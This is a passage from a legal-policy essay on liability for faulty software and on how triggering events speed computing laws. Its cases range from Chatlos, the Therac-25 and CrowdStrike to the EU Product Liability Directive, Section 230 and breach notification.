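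*Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* shows how much a contract's wording matters. A New Jersey company paid about $46,000 for a computer system that never did most of what the seller had promised. In 1980 an appeals court enforced the contract's exclusion of lost profits, even though the seller had failed to repair the system. But the contract did not cap damages at the purchase price, and the company eventually recovered about $202,000, because the promised system would have been worth far more than that price.

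The buyer may reply that it never agreed to the terms. Packaged software often came with a "shrink-wrap" licence inside the box, which customers could read only after paying. One appeals court refused to enforce such terms in 1991, but another enforced them in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million on a database of telephone listings, which it sold to consumers for less than it charged businesses. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online, which the licence prohibited. The court held him to the licence because he could have returned the product for a refund after reading the terms. Judge Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, argued the same year that cyberspace needed no special law.

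ProCD's licence restricted what the buyer could do with the product. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a seller's liability. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The court still enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

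Next, the buyer's lawyer may try negligence, which does not depend on a contract. But under the economic loss rule, which most states follow in some form, a buyer generally cannot sue in negligence over a defective product that caused only financial loss. The usual reasoning is that businesses can allocate financial risks in their contracts, while people do not usually bargain over the risk of injury.

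Clients can often sue doctors, lawyers and accountants for careless work even when the harm is purely financial. Software buyers asked courts to recognise a similar claim, "computer malpractice". The trial judge in the *Chatlos* case refused in 1979, reasoning that work does not create a higher duty just because it is technically complex and important to business. Later judges added that programmers, unlike doctors, need no licence and have no agreed professional standard. A few courts held computer consultants to a professional standard, including one that ruled against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney in 1989, but most did not follow them. The argument about the missing standard is partly circular, because programmers had little reason to agree on one while most courts would not hold them to it.

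### What happens to a $1 million loss

Suppose a wholesaler buys an ordering program for $20,000, and a bug cancels thousands of orders. The wholesaler loses $1 million. Of this, $30,000 is direct loss, because the program would have been worth $30,000 if it had worked and is worth nothing as delivered. The other $970,000 is lost profit and staff time.

| Legal position | The most the wholesaler can recover |
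|---|---|
| Sales law applies and the licence sets no limits | $1,000,000 |
| The licence excludes consequential damages | $30,000 |
| The licence also caps liability at the purchase price | $20,000 |
| The wholesaler sues in negligence | $0 |

Under a typical licence, the wholesaler gets back 2 percent of its loss. American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, so if the case costs $100,000 to bring, suing would leave the wholesaler worse off even if it won. Most buyers in this position do not sue, so judges get few chances to reconsider the rules.

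The cap can also leave the seller with little legal incentive to fix a bug before it does harm. Suppose the bug will hit ten of the seller's 5,000 customers as badly as it hit the wholesaler. It will do $10 million of harm, but the seller will owe at most $200,000. Finding and fixing the bug would cost $500,000, which is far less than the harm but more than the seller would owe. The seller might still fix it to protect its reputation, as many sellers do.

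### The Therac-25

The economic loss rule does not cover physical injury, so none of this limits an injured person's claim in the same way. The best-known software injuries came from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada, and three died as a result. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, reports that people have called these the worst accidents in the 35-year history of medical accelerators.

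The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it aimed a weak beam of electrons at the patient. For deep ones it used a beam about a hundred times stronger, with metal equipment in its path that turned the electrons into X-rays and cut the dose to a safe level. If the strong beam came on without this equipment in place, it hit the patient directly.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine's magnets took about eight seconds to set, and the software missed changes that a fast typist made in that time. The machine moved the metal equipment away for electron treatment but left the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator could continue by pressing one key, and did, giving the patient a second overdose. He died about five months later. The same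 error gave another patient in Tyler a fatal overdose the next month.

Engineers later found a different error behind an overdose in Yakima, Washington. Each time the software ran a set-up test, it added one to a counter that could only hold numbers from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero, and the software skipped its check of the equipment's position. In January 1987 an operator happened to press a button at that moment.

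These bugs were deadly because AECL reused much of its older machines' software in the Therac-25 but removed their hardware locks, which had shut off a dangerous beam whatever the software did. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, also had the Tyler bug, but there the locks only blew fuses.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) blame fear of lawsuits and lost business for making the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to find out. AECL modified the machines in September 1985 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, yet the following spring it told the Tyler hospital that it knew of no other overdoses. A patient treated at the Yakima hospital developed a striped burn in December 1985, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the machine was at fault until the later accidents were understood.

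The victims' lawsuits ended in out-of-court settlements, so liability law probably got them some money, but it produced no precedent on software and little public information. Regulators did more. AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to disable the cursor-up key. In May 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a plan to correct it. In February 1987, the month after the second Yakima overdose, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart recommended that hospitals stop routine use, and that summer AECL completed a plan that added independent hardware protection.

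About twenty months passed between the first Therac-25 overdose and the recommendation to stop using the machine, partly because manufacturers had to report dangerous failures to the FDA but hospitals did not. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. The Therac-25 was one of several failures that led to the act, and defective heart valves got more attention in Congress.

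### Where standards became duties

In 1996 the FDA issued a regulation that required makers of medical devices to control how they design their products, including by testing software and analysing its risks. IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software, followed in 2006, and the FDA accepts it as evidence that a company has developed its software properly. In February 2026 the agency wrote ISO 13485, an international standard on quality management for medical devices, into its regulation, so a manufacturer that breaks the standard now breaks American law.

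Aircraft software has a similar arrangement, though no disaster prompted it. In 1982 RTCA, a body where industry and government experts write aviation standards together, published DO-178, a standard for software in aircraft. The current version, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how serious a failure would be. Developers must meet 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash, 26 for software whose failure would be minor, and none if a failure would have no effect on safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way to show that software is safe, and although companies can propose other ways, few do.

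The rules merchants follow to protect card numbers came from card companies rather than a legislature. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in December 2004. They impose it by contract on the banks that process payments, and the banks impose it on merchants. A merchant that fails to comply can face fines and higher fees, and may eventually lose the ability to take cards. Nevada made compliance a legal duty in 2009, years after most large merchants had accepted the standard.

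Companies follow these standards because someone else can keep them out of the market. A manufacturer generally cannot sell a new heart monitor without the FDA's permission or an airliner without the FAA's, and few shops can survive without taking cards. The card companies also had their own reason to act, because a 1970 federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which left banks and merchants with most of the cost of fraud. Their private standard came after a statute had shifted most of the loss away from the customer, whereas a software licence generally leaves the loss with the customer.

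Ordinary business software has no such gatekeeper, so a company can ignore every voluntary standard and still sell its programs. The private-rules view therefore describes some industries well, but it leaves out the gatekeepers that made the rules binding.

The standards also have limits. In September 2013, auditors certified that the retailer Target met the payment card standard. A few weeks later, thieves began stealing data on about 40 million cards from it. Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 accidents were fairly unusual because they involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, so a program can do exactly what its designers asked and still be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that largely worked as specified pushed their noses down. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous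 that function was, and the strictness of the aviation software standard depends on that estimate. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls the backups too.

### Sellers ask for statutes

In the 1990s the software industry wanted its own statute, partly because courts disagreed about shrink-wrap licences. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) would have made such licences enforceable in every state that adopted it, provided that ordinary customers could return the product for a refund. It was first planned as a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, maintains jointly with a national commission that drafts model state laws. The institute withdrew its support in 1999, and the commission went ahead alone.

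Virginia and Maryland adopted the act in 2000, and no other state did. Librarians, consumer groups, insurance companies, large corporate customers and more than twenty state attorneys general opposed it. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from it. The commission gave up promoting it in 2003.

UCITA's failure counts against a simple form of the organised-interest view, since the industry most affected asked for a rule and mostly did not get it. One reason is that business customers were also organised. Another is that courts were already giving sellers most of what the act offered, so the industry lost little when it failed. Virginia and Maryland did enact it, which technically makes it a first binding rule for software contracts there, but it mostly confirmed terms sellers had already written.

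The industry did much better in Congress. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900, and companies expected a wave of lawsuits over the resulting failures. President Clinton signed the Y2K Act on July 20, 1999, more than five months before the date that everyone feared. It applied to failures that occurred before 2003 and did not affect claims for personal injury. Its main rules were:

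- A customer had to give notice before suing. The seller then had 30 days to respond and, if it offered to fix the problem, another 60 days to do so.
- Courts had to enforce the limits in written contracts, with narrow exceptions.
- A defendant generally paid only for its own share of the harm.
- Small businesses had a limit on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant.

The main federal statute on liability for faulty software was temporary, protected sellers, and passed before the harm it addressed had happened. American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and few serious failures occurred in January 2000, so nobody can tell how much difference the statute made.

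### The 2023 proposal and the CrowdStrike outage

The federal government changed its position in March 2023, when President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies would have to take reasonable care to secure their products, and those that followed recognised secure methods would get protection from lawsuits, known as a "safe harbor". The administration never sent Congress a bill, and Congress passed no such law.

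The government could also have used its position as a large customer to demand secure software. Days before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to require contractors to submit evidence that they developed their software securely. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025, and in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew an older rule that made agencies collect a simpler declaration from software suppliers.

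Between these events, on July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers around the world a faulty update, causing almost exactly the kind of failure the strategy was meant to address. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a twenty-first item in a list of twenty, which crashed Windows. Because the program loaded early each time a computer started, the computers kept crashing. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million machines, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover at most a fifth of that.

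Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and said that it lost $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions, less than 2 percent of Delta's claimed loss. Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024 and accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, meaning a failure to take even slight care. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for that. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to try to prove gross negligence, along with a claim of computer trespass.

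Passengers had signed no contract with CrowdStrike, but their suit against it failed in June 2025 because a federal judge in Texas held that the federal law deregulating airlines displaced their state-law claims. The Transportation Department investigated how Delta had treated its passengers, and iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the investigation has ended. Airlines have legal duties to stranded passengers, but CrowdStrike, whose update had stranded them, had no comparable duties.

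Congress held a hearing on the CrowdStrike outage, at which a company executive apologised, but passed no law. On the crisis view it should have passed one, because the outage was worldwide, easy to understand and clearly the result of one company's mistake, and a proposal was already available. But unlike the European Parliament at the time of the Snowden disclosures, Congress had no bill that a scandal could help pass.

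### Europe makes software a product

Under a 1985 European Union directive, manufacturers already had to pay for injuries and certain property damage caused by defective products even if they had been careful, a rule called strict liability. Lawyers disagreed about whether the directive's definition of a product included software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, settles the question by listing software as a product.

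Suppose a company sells a thermostat in 2027 and later sends it a faulty update. The heating fails on a freezing night, and a pipe bursts and does €8,000 of damage to the owner's home. The owner would claim as follows:

1. The owner normally has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, and must presume the link if the damage is typical of that defect. The company can try to rebut both.
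2. The company cannot escape by showing that the thermostat worked when it left the factory, because it controls the updates. A failure to send an update needed for safety can also make it liable.
3. If the owner has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
4. The company cannot rely on a limit in its terms of sale, because the directive bars contracts from reducing an injured person's claim.

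Under this directive, the owner could recover the €8,000 but not the price of the thermostat itself. The directive also covers loss of personal data and medically recognised psychological harm. It does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

It also leaves out most of the losses in American software cases. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for damage to property or data used solely for professional purposes. Mortenson, Delta and the imaginary wholesaler could not claim under it. In Europe, too, contracts will still largely determine who pays when a program costs a business money.

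The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made a small correction in May so that the new rules cover products that go on the market after December 8, 2026, instead of after December 9. Without it, a product first sold on the 9th would have fallen outside the new law. Products put on the market earlier stay under the old rules. The deadline for writing the directive into national law is still December 9, 2026.

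Many countries will be late in writing the directive into national law. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three of the 27 member states as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress. Germany has since finished. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on October 8 and that it appeared in the official gazette on October 27. It also reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on December 4. A directive does not by itself create duties between a company and its customers, so people in late countries may have to rely on older law for a while.

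The national laws will also differ a little. Under the directive, a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may drop this defence in some circumstances, and Covington (2025), another law firm, reports that Finland's draft does so.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) applies before any harm occurs, by setting security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most commercial software and connected devices. *Penalties*, a page in an online guide to the act, explains that manufacturers used to have little incentive to invest in security because the damage mostly fell on users. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

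The act's timetable has also held so far. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix is available to send a final report. The reporting platform opened the same day the duty began (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The main security requirements apply from December 11, 2027. The only formal correction to the act, in July 2025, changed a cross-reference in its article on fines.

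The technical standards are behind schedule, however, which matters because a company that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it meets the act's requirements. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) found that the Commission had not listed any standards by July 30, and that it proposed giving the drafters two more months. German industry has asked for the act itself to be postponed.

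The act will also make lawsuits easier. Under the revised directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, a missing security measure could therefore lead to a fine and help an injured person win in court.

The European Parliament approved the texts of both laws in March 2024, before the CrowdStrike outage, so the outage did not prompt them. The EU formally adopted them on October 23, three months after the outage. Industry did not ask for stricter liability either. BDI (2026), the main German industry federation, complained in the lobbying register that the changes tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive lawsuits, and it asked for a narrow interpretation. The Commission's reason for the change was that the old definitions no longer fitted digital products.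 The directive is therefore another European case, like Hesse's data protection act, of officials revising the law without waiting for a disaster.

The directive arrives 57 years after IBM's decision. Europeans got some narrower protection earlier. Britain's Consumer Rights Act of 2015 made sellers responsible when their carelessness lets digital content damage a consumer's device, and an EU directive that applied from 2022 gave consumers a right to a repair, a price reduction or a refund for faulty digital content. For American buyers the gap has lasted at least 57 years and is still open.

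### Should contracts decide?

The main argument for leaving liability to contract is that customers differ in how much they would lose from a failure. In the earlier example, an ordering program has 5,000 customers and ten failures that cost $1 million each. If the seller had to pay for every failure, it would need to charge each customer about $2,000 more, a rise of 10 percent. A small shop that would lose only $500 in a failure would then be paying for insurance it does not need. Each customer knows better than the seller how much it could lose, and can keep backups, buy insurance or negotiate a higher liability cap for a higher price. Large customers often do negotiate.

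Customers can also reduce the damage from software failures. Other large American airlines recovered from the CrowdStrike outage sooner than Delta, and CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems for its slower recovery. A rule that made the seller pay for everything would weaken the customer's reason to prepare. It might also favour big software companies, which can afford lawyers and insurance, over small ones.

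But this argument assumes that the loss is hard for the seller to prevent. In the example, fixing the bug costs $500,000, or $100 per customer, and prevents losses of $2,000 per customer. Customers would pay the extra $100 if they could tell which seller had fixed the bug. Usually they can't, because they cannot inspect the code and most licences contain similar limits on liability whatever the quality of the product. A careful seller therefore has higher costs but cannot show customers that its product is worth a higher price. Insurance spreads the loss but does little to prevent it.

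Contracts also don't protect people who never signed them. Delta's passengers and the Therac-25's patients had no chance to bargain over software, and if an airline negotiates a higher cap on its vendor's liability, its passengers may receive none of the money the vendor pays.

I think the argument for contract is strongest where two businesses understand the risk and the seller did not know about the fault, and weakest where the seller knew and kept quiet. In 2009 the American Law Institute proposed a rule for the second situation in its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. A seller who is paid for software would have to promise that it has no serious hidden defects the seller knows about, and no contract could remove that promise. Under that rule Mortenson would have had a real claim against Timberline. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a leading open-source group, jointly opposed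 it. The principles bind no court, and few courts have used them.

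## How much a single event speeds a law: four shorter cases

The gap in American law over faulty software has stayed open for decades, but other gaps in computing law closed within months of a single event. In May 2000 a computer worm spread from the Philippines around the world, and 41 days later the Philippine president signed a law against hacking.

Laws on computer misuse, online services and data breaches all followed soon after an event that lawmakers could point to. Software copyright had no such event, so it gives a rough idea of how long a law takes without one. In most of the quick cases, somebody had already written a bill or a larger one was already moving, and the event helped it pass. The event probably saved between one year and several. The quick laws were narrow, and some left questions that courts took decades to answer.

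### Software copyright, a gap without a crisis

A program can cost a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Suppose one costs $100,000 to write and $10 to copy. If the law stops buyers from copying it, the author can break even by selling it to 1,000 customers at $110 each. If the law allows copying, the first buyer can sell copies for $11, so the author has to recover the whole $100,000 from one sale.

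Copyright was an obvious remedy, but nobody knew whether it covered programs. In 1908 the Supreme Court had ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the music on it, because people could not read the holes. A program on magnetic tape seemed to have the same problem. In November 1961 North American Aviation, an aircraft maker, applied to register a program on tape with the US Copyright Office. The office was still considering it in April 1964, when John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia University, sent in two short programs. According to Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019), one had appeared in a student publication, which made it harder to refuse because the office would normally have registered anything else printed there.

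On May 19, 1964, the US Copyright Office announced that it would register programs as "books". It acknowledged doubts about whether a program was an author's writing and whether a version only a machine could read was a copy, but its policy was to settle doubts in the applicant's favour. Nobody tested this practice in court. Patry (2003) reports in *Copyright and Computer Programs* that the office had registered only about 2,000 programs by 1978, partly because owners feared that depositing a program would reveal its secrets.

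Congress was revising the whole copyright statute in these years and deliberately left computers out. In 1967 a House committee mentioned "the dangers of legislating prematurely in this area of exploding technology", according to the legislative history in the *Final Report* (1978) of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU). At a meeting in July 1967, about 150 representatives of authors, publishers, librarians and computer users unanimously supported creating this expert body. Senators wanted it partly to keep arguments about computers from delaying the rest of the revision. Congress did not create it until 1974, and it reported on July 31, 1978.

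All the commissioners thought programs needed legal protection, for much the same reason as in the $100,000 example, but they disagreed about the form. CONTU's majority preferred copyright, which they thought would need only small changes to the law. The novelist John Hersey dissented, arguing that a finished program was a machine part and not a text. The government later made a similar argument about Bernstein's encryption code. Congress made the majority's changes in a patent bill after brief testimony, and President Carter signed it on December 12, 1980.

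The courts then confirmed the result. Franklin Computer had copied Apple's operating system to make a machine that could run Apple II programs. Franklin argued that an operating system was part of the machine, and that copyright did not cover code stored in a chip for a computer to read. In August 1983 an appeals court rejected both arguments. FindLaw's *Digital Copyrights in an Analog World* notes that Microsoft and another software company submitted briefs supporting Apple.

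CONTU wrote in 1978 that computer programs had been almost unknown 25 years earlier, which puts their first use at about 1953. The first statute to define them came about 27 years later, in 1980. Congress had arguably covered them already in its 1976 revision of copyright law, whose definition of a "literary work" included works on tapes, disks and cards. The gap did little visible harm, because the Copyright Office had interpreted the old law generously since 1964 and companies could rely on contracts and trade secrets.

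### Computer misuse in three countries

*The United States.* The notes on regulatory lags put the lag for hacking at about 30 years, counting from the mid-1960s, when people tricked the telephone network into giving them free calls. The first federal statute came in 1984, so about 20 years is a better figure. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and Florida had passed the first state law in 1978.

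Ribicoff's bill never passed. In the summer of 1983, cinemas showed *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. That August, newspapers reported that real teenagers in Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. Congress held hearings that autumn and passed a law in October 1984, about fourteen months after the news. The law protected little more than classified information, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offences of fraud, damage and trading in passwords.

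*Britain.* Prestel was an information service that customers reached by telephone from 1979, using a ten-digit number and a password. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's numbers and passwords to read information, change stored data and run up charges on customers' accounts.

Britain had no law against this, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act of 1981, they were guilty only if they had made a "false instrument", which could be a disc or tape holding information. The prosecution argued that the instrument was the part of Prestel's memory that held the number and password for the moment it took to check them. A jury convicted both men in 1986, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions the next year. The court pointed out that the false instrument and the machine it had supposedly deceived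 were the same thing.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed on April 21, 1988. In *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon reasoned that to record or store information means to keep it for an appreciable time. He also agreed with the Court of Appeal that there was no reason to regret the failure of a "Procrustean attempt" to make the forgery act fit. The Court of Appeal had added that whether to create a new offence was a matter for the legislature.

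This was a partial setback for the view that courts can stretch general law to cover new conduct. Soon after Parliament passed a special statute, the Court of Appeal upheld another hacker's conviction under the ordinary criminal damage law of 1971, because he had altered data on the disks. The older law apparently did not cover hackers who looked around without damaging anything.

The Scottish Law Commission's *Computer Crime* (1987) proposed a new offence ten months before the Lords ruled. Five days after the ruling, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a minister replied that the government would wait for the Law Commission of England and Wales. That commission reported in October 1989. Michael Colvin, a Conservative member of Parliament, then introduced a private member's bill based closely on its proposals.

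Colvin's evidence was thin. According to Hansard (1990), he told the House that officials had verified 270 cases of misuse in five years, of which six had reached court and three had ended in convictions for fraud. He put the annual cost at between £400 million and £2 billion, but conceded in May that nobody could quote a substantiated figure. A stronger example was a disk that somebody had posted to more than 20,000 computer users the previous December. After 90 uses, it would impair the computer's memory unless the owner sent money to Panama. Colvin also compared his bill to the special laws on the first motor cars, though the red flag rule suggests that such laws can be too restrictive.

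The Computer Misuse Act became law on June 29, 1990, 26 months after the Lords' ruling and eleven years after Prestel opened.

*The Philippines.* On May 4, 2000, the ILOVEYOU worm began to spread by email as an attachment that looked like a love letter. It sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book, and estimates of the damage ran up to $10 billion. Investigators soon identified Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in Manila, who admitted he might have released it by accident. But no Philippine law specifically prohibited hacking or spreading a virus, and the charges investigators tried to use did not fit.

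President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act on June 14 (Philippine Congress, *Republic Act No. 8792*, 2000). The law could not apply to what de Guzman had done in May, and prosecutors dropped the case in August. According to CBS News, they found that the charges either did not cover hacking or lacked enough evidence.

The 41 days are misleading on their own. Cutler (2000) reported in Voice of America's *Philippines / Cyber Law* that the bill had been in the Philippine Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. Most of the Philippine House of Representatives' *Electronic Commerce Act of 2000* (2000) deals with electronic documents, signatures and contracts, though it also covers hacking, which it defines to include "any unauthorized access into or interference in a computer system/server". Ordinary Filipinos had been able to use the internet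 since 1994, so the gap lasted about six years from first use.

### Section 230 and who asked for it

Before the internet, American courts had a workable rule that distributors of other people's words, such as bookshops, were liable for illegal material only if they knew, or had reason to know, what it contained. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge applied this rule to CompuServe, which had offered online services to home users since 1979. The judge compared the company to a library and dismissed a claim over a defamatory newsletter it carried.

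Prodigy, its main competitor, advertised itself as suitable for families and employed moderators to remove offensive messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused the investment firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a Prodigy bulletin board, and the firm sued. On May 24, 1995, a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, so it could be liable for users' messages even if it did not know about them. An online service therefore faced less legal risk if it let users post anything. The ruling bound no other court, but it got a great deal of press coverage, according to Kosseff's testimony to a Senate committee (*The PACT Act and Section 230*, 2020).

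Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill on June 30, 37 days after the Prodigy ruling. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it protects services that remove material they find objectionable. The House added it to a large telecommunications bill on August 4 by 420 votes to 4. President Clinton signed the telecommunications bill on February 8, 1996, eight and a half months after the ruling and about 17 years after CompuServe's service began.

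The Prodigy ruling was one of several reasons the law passed quickly. In June 1995 the Senate had voted 84 to 16 for the Communications Decency Act, Senator James Exon's proposal to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. House members who disliked it needed an alternative, and Cox and Wyden presented their bill as a way to help parents without government censorship. They attached it to the telecommunications bill, which would probably have passed anyway, so it did not have to pass on its own. Congress enacted both proposals, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of Exon's.

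Accounts differ on who wanted the law. Cox (2020) says that "No company or lobbyist contacted me" and that he acted after reading news reports about Prodigy. He also denies that the aim was to protect an infant industry. Kosseff (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found that technology companies and civil liberties groups worked on the draft, and that many of its opening statements came from a report organised by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. In Kosseff (2019), *The Law That Keeps Twitter Free From Lawsuits*, Wyden also recalls the industry's needs, asking why anybody would invest in a technology company if they could be personally liable.

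Both accounts can be mostly right if Cox is describing how the idea began and Kosseff how the text took shape. Kosseff is probably more reliable on the drafting, because he interviewed both sponsors, while Cox was defending his own law 25 years later. Companies therefore seem to have helped with a rule they had not demanded. This supports the organised-interest view less strongly than critics of Section 230 usually assume. More important, Kosseff found little sign that any interest group seriously opposed the bill.

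### Telling people about a data breach

Organisations had kept computer files on people since the 1960s, but for decades few had any general duty to tell those people when somebody stole the files. In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state payroll database with records on about 265,000 employees, reportedly including state legislators. Officials discovered the breach in May and announced it about two weeks later.

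The governor approved the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) on September 25, less than six months after the break-in, and the law took effect on July 1, 2003. Any business or state agency that held Californians' personal information on computers had to tell them if an unauthorised person acquired it. The duty applied only to unencrypted information, so companies could avoid it by encrypting their files. According to FindLaw's *California Raises the Bar on Data Security and Privacy*, the bill passed almost unanimously.

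Other states did little until February 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information, admitted that it had sold data on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate customers. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notice. Officials in other states asked why their residents had not been told, and the company then notified the rest. Bingisser (2008), in *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, reports that more than half the states soon passed notification laws, mostly modeled on California's.

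The last states, South Dakota and Alabama, took much longer, acting in March 2018, within a year of the Equifax breach. Alabama's law gives companies 45 days to notify people if the breach is reasonably likely to cause them substantial harm (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law*, 2018). Notification laws reached all fifty states fifteen years after California's took effect and thirteen years after ChoicePoint.

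Congress has required notification in some fields, such as health care, but has never passed a general law. *50 out of 50*, a note by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, mentions constant pressure for a single national rule. Preemption was again the obstacle. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argued against preemption before a House committee in 2009, according to its *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). Once every state had a law, people already received notices, so companies were the main group that still wanted a federal statute.

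### What an event adds

| Case | First use | Trigger | First binding rule | Trigger to rule | First use to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software copyright, US | about 1953 | None | December 1980 | – | 27 years |
| Computer misuse, US | mid-1960s | Teenage hackers, August 1983 | October 1984 | 14 months | about 20 years |
| Computer misuse, Britain | 1979 | Lords' ruling, April 1988 | June 1990 | 26 months | 11 years |
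| Computer misuse, Philippines | 1994 | ILOVEYOU, May 2000 | June 2000 | 41 days | 6 years |
| Online services, US | 1979 | Prodigy ruling, May 1995 | February 1996 | 8.5 months | 17 years |
| Breach notification, California | 1960s | Payroll break-in, April 2002 | September 2002 | under 6 months | about 40 years |

The time from trigger to rule also reflects earlier work, so it helps to compare proposals with and without a triggering event. CONTU's recommendations had no such event and took 28 months to become law, even though hardly anyone in Congress resisted them. Ribicoff's bill had failed to pass in the six years before the Milwaukee break-ins, and a law passed fourteen months after them. The Philippine bill had waited four years before the worm, and a law passed six weeks after it.

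So once a text exists, an event seems to bring a law forward by one to several years. This is a rough estimate from a few cases in different countries. CONTU's proposals were also less urgent, because the Copyright Office was already registering programs.

An event speeds a law less when no one has drafted the text yet. Britain took 26 months to pass its law after the Lords' ruling, and it spent 18 of them waiting for the Law Commission's report and only eight on the bill. Section 230 is a partial exception, because Cox and Wyden wrote their bill after the Prodigy ruling but could attach it to a much larger one. Most states already had the California statute to use as their text.

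Each event exposed a specific gap in the law, which is more useful to a legislator than general alarm. In Britain and the Prodigy case, court rulings exposed the gap. In the Philippines, prosecutors had a suspect but no crime to charge him with. ChoicePoint's letters showed that most Americans had no right to such a warning. Each event also suggested a remedy that a short statute could provide, such as a new offence or a duty to send a letter.

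Few of these laws had determined opponents. Hackers had no lobby, and nobody in the House spoke against Cox and Wyden's amendment. But a vivid event does not always produce a law this fast, as the CrowdStrike outage and the Equifax breach showed.

### What speed cost

The usual example of a hasty statute is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, with its vague phrase "exceeds authorized access". In 2008 prosecutors used it against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false MySpace profile to deceive a thirteen-year-old girl, who later killed herself. They argued that Drew had committed a crime by breaking MySpace's terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but a judge overturned the verdict because upholding it would have let any website owner decide what was a crime.

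The Supreme Court narrowed the phrase in *Van Buren* in 2021, 35 years after Congress wrote it. The court held that people exceed their access when they open parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motives. A clerk who may open customer files but not payroll files commits an offence by opening the payroll files, but not by looking up a neighbour in the customer files. The court did not decide whether a written policy can put a file off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

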